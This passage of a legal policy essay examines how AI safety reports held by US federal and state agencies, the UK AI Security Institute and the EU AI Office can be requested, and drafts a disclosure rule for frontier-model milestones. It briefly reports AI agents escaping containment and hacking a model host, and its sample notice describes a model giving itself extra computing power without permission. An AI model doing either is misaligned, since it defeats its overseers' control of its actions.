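Another 28 records are messages to AI developers listing which "trusted partners" may have early access to a model. The government withheld them under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, explaining that the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A customer list is a good example of confidential commercial information. But the government itself decided which customers to approve, just as the Federal Reserve itself decides to make a loan. The names might still reveal who a developer's customers are, so a court would have to decide how much of each list the approvals expose.

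The government withheld the seven-page framework itself under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Exemption 5 is doubtful because a finished policy that outside companies have discussed with officials is hard to describe as an internal deliberation. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House had declared the framework complete and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for a presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government.

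Classification is a bigger obstacle. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. But according to El-Mallawany, the White House had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. The August report may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the document after the request arrived, which the rules permit if a senior official takes part in the decision and reviews the document individually. A judge would probably want to know when the document was classified.

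Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, filed his own request for the framework. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another policy group, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". FOIA similarly requires agencies to release the parts of a record that can be separated from exempt material. Even if the government properly classified the tests and the scores that trigger review, it would have to explain why it could not release any of the seven pages with those details removed.

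## Access requests to US states, the UK and the EU

A journalist who can't get documents from NIST can also ask a state emergency office, a British government department or the European Commission, any of which may hold documents about the same model. Statutes in three US states exempt most of these documents from access requests. In the UK and the EU, officials can usually withhold documents only if they find that release would cause some harm, and the developer has to help them show it.

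### What California receives about internal use

Suppose the developer's staff have been using the March model for their own research since it finished training. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* page describes the secure portal that developers use to file these summaries, which also takes reports of critical safety incidents.

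The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could probably leave out the test score. The developer might even omit the March result by arguing that rapid AI research is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, an argument it could also make for its public report.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential.

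SB 53 exempts three kinds of record from California's Public Records Act: incident reports, internal-use summaries, and reports from employees under the act's whistleblower provisions. The exemption has no harm test, so a requester cannot overcome it by showing that a summary is harmless or that the public needs it. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on access. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that releasing the records might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention trade secrets.

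The exemption covers the reports. It does not list Cal OES staff memos analyzing a summary, so the office would need another ground for withholding what its staff added.

Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A copy held by a federal agency falls under FOIA. California's exemption does not apply there, so the developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another federal exemption. SB 53 does not give the same permission for internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

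### What California may publish

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither may include information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, lists the first Cal OES report as due on January 1, 2027. The law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may not even learn how many developers sent one.

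The first incident report may be very short. Most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, state officials said the episode did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

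Anonymity will also be difficult because there are so few developers. If Cal OES's report counts one theft of model weights in a year when newspapers covered one such theft, readers will know which developer was the victim. Cal OES can avoid this by describing incidents vaguely, but then legislators will learn little from the report.

California may soon collect more information. On November 18, state officials recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and transparency about automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also concluded that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If legislators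 adopt these recommendations, they will also have to extend the exemption to any new reports, because it covers only the reports it names.

### New York and Illinois

New York's reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT must agree to any reporting schedule other than the standard three months. It may forward internal-use summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and the forwarded copies are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law.

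The exemption for DIGIT's own copies appears to contain a drafting error. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts reports on internal use that developers make "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But section 1421 covers the documents that developers publish, and the duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 1422, so a requester could argue that the summaries are not exempt. I think a court would reject this, because the exemption would otherwise apply to nothing and section 1422 itself provides for confidential submission. Still, New York courts read exemptions narrowly. A developer should mark its trade secrets in each summary, since the state's general records law protects those separately.

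Illinois made a similar mistake with a different record. Its law exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 only explains that the act's duties add to those in other laws. The cross-reference for internal-use summaries is correct. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted incident reports, unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers, if the state receives them. It amended the state's Freedom of Information Act to match. The developer must post the redacted audit report on its website.

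New York will publish annual reports on incidents from 2028, and Illinois will do so by January 2029. These reports may cover anything the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety, so they could include general lessons from the internal-use summaries. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also allows DIGIT to consider further requirements, including reporting after an incident.

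States may want to pool what they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. But New York's exemption doesn't bind other states. California, for example, exempts reports that developers file under its own act, and a summary from New York might not count as one. A developer should ask DIGIT to check a state's law before sharing anything with that state.

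### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which answers requests for AISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone in the world can make a request. The department normally has 20 working days to reply, but can take longer if it needs to weigh the public interest.

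Suppose AISI tests the unreleased model in April. The developer supplies its prompts and software tools, and AISI finds that the model succeeds in eight of ten runs. In May the journalist asks AISI for all of this material.

Section 43 of the act protects trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests. "Likely" requires a real and significant risk. Even when the section applies, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Unlike Exemption 4 in the US, section 43 can cover information that officials produced themselves, so AISI's own score could qualify.

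The developer has to supply evidence that disclosure would harm it. In a 2006 case, someone had asked Derry City Council in Northern Ireland for the terms on which the airline Ryanair used its airport. The council argued that disclosure would hurt Ryanair. The tribunal disregarded this argument because Ryanair had submitted no evidence and the council was only guessing. It found some risk to the council's own commercial interests but decided that the public interest favored disclosure.

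Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The developer's prompts and tools fit this exemption well. AISI's score probably doesn't, because AISI produced it. The act's public-interest test does not apply to section 41, but the law of confidence has its own version. A court will not enforce a confidence if the public interest in disclosure is stronger, so the department starts by presuming that the information should stay confidential, then asks whether the public interest justifies releasing it.

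Section 24 applies where withholding information is required to safeguard national security. The public-interest test applies here too, but a minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, unless someone appeals successfully. Section 23 protects information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, with no public-interest test when the department holds it. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of one of those agencies, GCHQ, so the results of any joint testing of a model's hacking abilities may be exempt from disclosure.

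AISI often publishes its findings, and section 22A protects ongoing research if early release would harm the project or the people involved. The journalist's timing therefore matters, as it does at NIST, because the department will have fewer arguments for withholding the score once the developer has advertised a similar figure.

Nobody appears to have obtained an AISI report on an unreleased model this way. The department's best-known response to a request about AI came in 2025, when the magazine *New Scientist* asked for the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The department refused at first because the records mixed personal and official use, but it released the official ones after the magazine limited its request to those. They showed that Kyle had asked the chatbot which podcasts he should appear on. The case did not test the commercial or security exemptions, but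 it shows that narrowing a request can help.

A requester who is refused can ask the department to reconsider, then complain to the UK's independent information regulator, which can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to a tribunal.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. This threshold is a tenth of the US states'. The Commission may therefore know about a model months before its launch. Developers must also report serious incidents and provide technical documentation on request.

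Most of the detail comes through the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its full safety framework, including estimates of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. By the time it puts a model on the market, it normally also submits a model report with test results, sample outputs, any outside evaluators' reports and its reasons for going ahead. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

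The AI Office's files may therefore hold the score, the test method and a forecast, all of which the developer in the example has been trying to keep out of its securities filings and state reports.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security, request only data that they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. However, they must do so "in accordance with Union or national law", and EU law includes a public right of access to documents.

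Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, the right to request any document the Commission holds, including documents it received from a company, without giving a reason. The Commission may also answer requests from elsewhere. It must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, as instructions for getting help with a weapon might, and no public interest can override that refusal. When it is unclear whether an exception applies, the Commission must consult the company, but the company cannot veto disclosure.

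### What the medicines cases require

The EU's Court of Justice explained how specific a company's objection to disclosure has to be in two judgments of January 22, 2020. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA*, another drug company had asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the report of a clinical trial of Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The agency decided to release most of the report but removed some passages, including PTC's method of measuring the drug's concentration and its discussions with the US drug regulator. PTC argued that the whole report was confidential and would help competitors. *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA* concerned toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

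Both challenges failed. The Court held that a company must explain how releasing particular information could specifically and actually undermine its commercial interests, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC had not shown the agency which further passages would do harm. Advocate General Gerard Hogan had advised the Court to rule the other way. He thought the agency should generally presume such reports confidential because they are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors. The Court answered that an EU body may use a general presumption in some cases but does not have to.

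"Competitors would benefit from our test results" would therefore be a weak objection to releasing the developer's model report. A stronger objection would identify the page that describes how 40 copies of the model divided the work, and explain how a rival could use the arrangement. The developer could make a similar case for its forecast, but would struggle to make one for the bare statement that the model crossed a threshold. It should make these points before the Commission decides, because the EU courts judge a decision on the information available when officials made it.

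The comparison with medicines favors disclosure less than it first appears to, because drug companies have a protection that AI developers lack. EU law separately stops makers of generic drugs from relying on another company's trial data for several years, so a competitor that obtains a trial report still can't use it freely. The Commission could also claim a general presumption that its files are confidential when it investigates an AI developer. The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption for the documents in a cartel investigation in a 2014 case about the energy company EnBW. The argument seems weaker for a routine model report submitted at launch, which looks much more like a drug company's application. The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on a request for the AI Office's files.

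### The rules side by side

| Holder | Default | Main exemption | Can the public interest override it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers' reports are closed | SB 53: incident reports, internal-use summaries, employee reports | No | The office, then a state court |
| New York's DIGIT | Developers' reports are closed | RAISE Act: incident reports and internal-use summaries | No | The department, then a state court |
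| Illinois's emergency management agency | Developers' reports are closed | SB 315: the same three as California, plus unredacted audit reports and working papers | No | The agency, then the attorney general's public access counselor or a state court |
| UK's AI Security Institute | Open unless exempt | Section 43, commercial interests | Yes | The department, then the information regulator and a tribunal |
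| EU's AI Office | Open unless an exception applies | Regulation 1049/2001, commercial interests | Yes | The Commission, then the EU's General Court |

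## Drafting a reporting rule that fits these laws

The three state safety laws don't require a developer to report publicly on a model that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a set of suggestions for legislators, has the same gap because it ties publication to deployment. A state legislator might want to close the gap by requiring developers to report, before release, that a model has crossed a threshold.

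The drafter first has to decide who sets the threshold for reporting. A threshold the developer wrote itself is legally safer, because "we met our own threshold" is close to a plain fact, and states can compel companies to disclose facts more easily than opinions. But the developer could loosen the threshold when it expects a result that would meet it, so the rule should apply the wording that was public when the test began.

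### A public notice or a confidential report

A public notice informs all investors but gives up secrecy. A confidential report lets officials study evidence that would help rivals or criminals if published, but it gives more people the chance to trade on the news. The developer also still has to avoid half-truths in its own filings.

Kolt and colleagues favor confidential reporting. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would go to government and independent experts, but not to the public. Other developers would receive it only if they contributed reports of their own, which gives companies a reason to take part.

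The drafter can combine the two forms by putting the facts that have little value as secrets in a short notice and the evidence in a confidential annex.

### A bare statement, a band or an exact score

A bare statement that a model crossed a threshold gives rivals the least information, but it reveals little about how reliably the model performs. Requiring an exact score before launch would invite much stronger trade secret and takings claims. Reporting a band is a compromise if the band is informative. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was not very informative because it had no lower limit.

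An exact score can also look more precise than it is. If a model succeeds in nine of ten independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so "at least half" conveys much of what ten runs can establish. The easiest way to report such a band is to define the threshold as success in at least half of ten or more runs. A bare statement that the model met the threshold then includes the band.

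### The timing and the promise of confidentiality

The developer should publish the notice within a few business days of deciding that the model crossed the threshold, and it should have to make that decision without unreasonable delay. It should post the notice on its own website and the state's at the same time, after the New York market closes at 4 p.m. A listed developer should also file the notice on Form 8-K, because posting on a state website alone might not satisfy Regulation FD, the rule against selective disclosure. Posting after the close is an imperfect safeguard because some trading continues into the evening and prediction markets never close.

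After *Monsanto*, a statute that guarantees confidentiality for "all information submitted" could give developers a property claim over facts that the state later needs to publish. The law should instead list what is never confidential, what stays confidential until launch and what stays confidential indefinitely. It should also let the agency warn the public in an emergency. The state should still promise some confidentiality in writing, because a written assurance strengthens the case for withholding any copy that reaches a federal agency.

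### The SEC's rule for cybersecurity incidents

The SEC (2023) made similar choices when it wrote Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. It had proposed that companies also state whether the attack was continuing, whether data had been stolen and whether they had fixed the problem. Some commenters objected that these details would help attackers. The final rule requires companies to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. They need not give technical details that would hamper their response.

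The company has four business days to report the incident after deciding that it is material. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay in making that decision include postponing a board committee's meeting and changing the internal criteria for reporting an incident to managers. The SEC refused to let companies wait for their next quarterly report, because the delay could then range from weeks to months, depending on when in the reporting cycle they made the decision. It also rejected a trigger based on a percentage of revenue, because reputational damage may be serious but hard to measure.

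The US Attorney General can delay publication for up to 30 days if publishing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can extend the delay by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a substantial risk to national security can justify 60 more, for a total of 120 days. The company needs an order from the SEC for any further delay.

The Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023) explains that the main question is whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. A delay might be justified if attackers used a software flaw that nobody can fix yet, or if the news would disrupt a police operation. A delay can cover just part of the information, such as the nature of the attack but not its date. The department expects companies can usually avoid the danger by describing the incident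 in general terms. By December 2024, only one company had disclosed that it sought a delay, according to Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* (2024).

A state could copy this test for AI. The fact that a model can help design a weapon would not by itself justify a delay, because stating it in general terms gives nobody instructions. A finding that the model can break into a widely used system might justify a delay until engineers have fixed the flaw. KPMG notes that, according to SEC staff, consulting the Justice Department about a delay does not necessarily mean that an incident is material. A similar provision for AI would let a developer ask for advice without conceding that its model has crossed a threshold.

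### What companies have filed

The first filings were fast but not very informative. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) found that companies were disclosing incidents before they had analyzed the financial effects. Hunton's *An Update on the SEC's Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* found that the first six companies mostly described their incidents in general terms that followed the rule's wording. By the end of 2024, 26 companies had used Item 1.05, which is for material incidents. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) found that seven of them identified a material impact in their first filing, two more did so in an amendment, and the other 17 did not identify one.

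SEC staff tried to stop this in May 2024, when Gerding (2024) encouraged companies to use a different item, such as the voluntary Item 8.01, for incidents they had not determined to be material (*Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). Seventeen companies had used Item 1.05 before his statement, and nine did so in the rest of the year. Over the same periods in 2024, the number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28.

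AT&T still used Item 1.05 that July, after hackers stole call and text records for nearly all its customers. The company said it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. SEC staff asked why it had chosen that item, and rejected its argument that an incident could be material without a material impact to describe.

Vague filings are less harmful than false ones. In January 2021 the bank Flagstar filed a notice saying it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken names, social security numbers and account balances. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in 2024 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Its notice predated Item 1.05. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), 29 companies had used Item 1.05 and 50 had used Item 8.01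 by May 2026, and the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing.

Strauss and colleagues think the cybersecurity rule has worked, because companies now report incidents more promptly and comparably. The filings support the claim about speed, with a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and reporting it. They are weaker evidence that investors learn much from the first report.

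Companies must also amend their filings within four business days of obtaining missing information. But they don't say when they obtained it, so outsiders can't tell whether they met the deadline, according to National Law Review's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). An AI rule can avoid this problem by requiring developers to report the dates of the tests and of their decision.

### Where the comparison breaks down

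Companies would usually rather not announce a cyberattack, but a developer about to raise money might welcome a legal reason to announce a new capability. A reporting rule for AI capabilities therefore has to guard against exaggeration as well as nondisclosure.

The attackers already know about a cyberattack, whereas a rival may not know that a capability is possible. Delaying disclosure also achieves less for a capability. A company can use 120 days to repair a security flaw, after which publication does little harm, but a developer's result will still encourage competitors when it is published later.

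The triggers differ too. Item 1.05 depends on whether investors would care, a judgment companies have struggled to make within days. A threshold written in advance is easier to apply, although people can still disagree about how much help the testers gave the model.

### A model report

Suppose the developer's published framework contains an AI research milestone. A model meets it by completing, within a week and in at least half of ten or more runs, a project that would take five specialists three months. The developer began testing in March and decided on Monday, April 27, that the model had met the milestone. A rule with a four-day deadline would require this notice by Friday evening:

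> On April 27 we determined that an unreleased model had met the AI research milestone in our safety framework. In at least half of the test runs we began in March, it used our internal tools to complete a project in a week that would take five specialists three months. In some runs the model gave itself extra computing power without permission, and outside evaluators have not finished checking the results. Only our staff and those evaluators can use the model, and we have tightened its security. We may release it up to three months late.

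The developer sends the annex to the state agency on the same day. The reporting law needs its own exemption from the state's public-records act, because existing exemptions cover only the reports they name.

| Contents of the annex | Exemption for the state's copy | Likely exemption for a federal copy | End of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, with and without the internal tools | Reporting law | Exemption 4 | Launch, or one year if the model stays internal |
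| Tasks, prompts and internal tools | Reporting law and trade secret protection | Exemption 4 | No fixed date |
| Outside evaluators' findings so far | Reporting law | Exemption 4 | Launch, except for their test methods |
| Location of the software flaw that the model used | Reporting law | Exemption 3 if shared under the 2015 cybersecurity act while in force | Repair of the flaw |
| Security measures | Reporting law | Exemption 4 | No fixed date |

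The annex leaves out the training method and the forecast for the next model. Officials can check the notice without these details, and if the agency never receives them, nobody can leak them from its files or obtain them through a records request. The developer also keeps a dated list of everyone who knows the result, and officials can inspect the list at the developer's offices.

If Congress wrote the rule instead, it could protect the whole annex by naming FOIA's Exemption 3 in the statute.

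### Testing the draft

A lawyer can check for misleading omissions by reading the notice beside the annex and asking whether an investor who saw both would feel deceived by the notice. In the earlier example, a single copy of the model succeeded in only two of ten runs, so leaving out the words "internal tools" would suggest that customers could expect the same performance. The notice includes the sentence about computing power because "we have tightened its security" might otherwise sound like routine caution. If the evaluators later find that the test questions were in the training data, the developer should have to correct the notice within four business days.

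A state can exempt honest mistakes from its own penalties but not from federal securities law. Even the SEC's Item 1.05 gives companies only some protection from fraud claims over a failure to file on time, and none for filing something false. A listed developer must also check whether investors need more than the three sentences, such as the expected cost of the delay.

Giving the annex to the agency does not normally count as selective disclosure, but the agency should not pass it to the state pension fund, which invests in shares. Kolt and colleagues' plan to share risk findings among developers needs similar care, because Google, for example, is both a developer and a large shareholder in Anthropic. In a second statement, Gerding (2024) wrote that SEC rules generally do not prohibit companies from privately sharing information about cybersecurity incidents if they follow Regulation FD.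 For Anthropic, that would mean having Google sign a confidentiality agreement before it receives any findings.

The notice makes the developer disclose one possible trade secret, that its model met the milestone, and the annex protects the rest. The drafter should not copy the redaction rule in Anthropic's proposal, which would also let developers remove "confidential business information". Almost everything about an unreleased model fits that description, including the fact that it met the milestone.

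To weaken any takings claim, the rule should cover only tests that begin after it takes effect, and the state could offer a benefit in return for the notice, such as protection from some lawsuits. Courts might still award compensation if a surprising result is published before launch, since this can give rivals a head start.

A journalist who asks the state for the annex will not get it before launch, but can read the main finding in the notice. The exemption should also cover the parts of staff memos that repeat the annex, which California's current exemption does not clearly do. It should not cover the agency's own conclusions. A state exemption does not bind federal agencies, so the state agency should mark each exempt passage before it sends them a copy.

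### Costs that remain

Rivals learn on May 1 that the milestone is achievable, about a month before the planned launch in June. If the developer postpones the launch until September to make the model safer, rivals get about four months' notice instead. The rule therefore disadvantages a cautious developer more than a hasty one. A developer could also avoid reporting by not running the test, so the rule has to require testing on a schedule.

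Insiders have been able to trade since March. The SEC decided against a special trading ban for cybersecurity incidents because insider trading law already applied and the time before disclosure would be short. That reasoning doesn't fit a finding that sixty people have known about for weeks. The rule could require developers to bar those people from trading as soon as the first run succeeds, and bar officials who read the annex from trading until the notice is public. Both bans should cover prediction markets and other companies' shares. They would burden staff, especially if the result turned out to be wrong.

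The public also has to take the notice on trust. The notice could include an outside evaluator's conclusion, but waiting for one would delay publication. A simpler improvement would be to let the agency state publicly, after reading the annex, whether it considers the notice fair. Readers still couldn't examine the evidence, but the developer would know that someone outside the company had compared the notice with the scores.

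### Whether general securities law is enough

Opponents of a dedicated rule can point out that Anthropic told investors about its threshold even though no such rule required it. Fraud law already punishes half-truths, and companies can announce anything important under Item 8.01. A materiality standard adapts as models improve, while a milestone written this year may be trivial in two years. The cybersecurity filings suggest that a short deadline produces reports with little information, and under general securities law a developer can often finish its tests before disclosing the results.

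The SEC is also unlikely to adopt such a rule on its own. In 2026 it proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules, which it believed exceeded its statutory authority, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes a statement that Congress knows how to direct the SEC if it wants rules on emissions and other non-financial issues. Commissioner Hester Peirce called for a "merit-neutral, materiality-centric" approach. The same objection would apply to an SEC rule requiring companies to report AI milestones whether or not investors cared about them.

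The main reply is that securities law doesn't cover some of the most important cases. OpenAI has no public shareholders and files no quarterly reports, so it could meet the same milestone as Anthropic without telling the public. Strauss and colleagues would make such companies register with the SEC sooner by counting the people behind investment vehicles as separate shareholders and capping private fundraising. They suggest a limit of $1 billion over a company's lifetime, or 250 shareholders. This would bring in large developers, but they would only have to disclose what matters to investors.

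A finding can reveal a danger without meeting that standard. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $400 billion discovers that an internal model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Safeguards cost $40 million, or 0.01% of revenue, and the company never planned to sell the model. Its lawyers could argue that the finding is immaterial. Investors might disagree, because a catastrophe could ruin the company even if the chance of one is small, but the SEC's forms might still not require a report if that outcome was not reasonably likely. The finding also matters to people who own no shares.

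On balance, these cases justify a dedicated rule, but it belongs in a safety statute rather than in the SEC's forms. The SEC made a similar distinction in 2023, explaining that confidential reports under a federal cybersecurity law help the government respond to threats, while Item 1.05 disclosures inform investors. A safety statute can cover private companies and findings that don't affect profits. The agency that receives the annexes needs enough staff to read them, and the penalty needs to be large enough that a developer wouldn't choose to pay it to keep a valuable result secret until launch.
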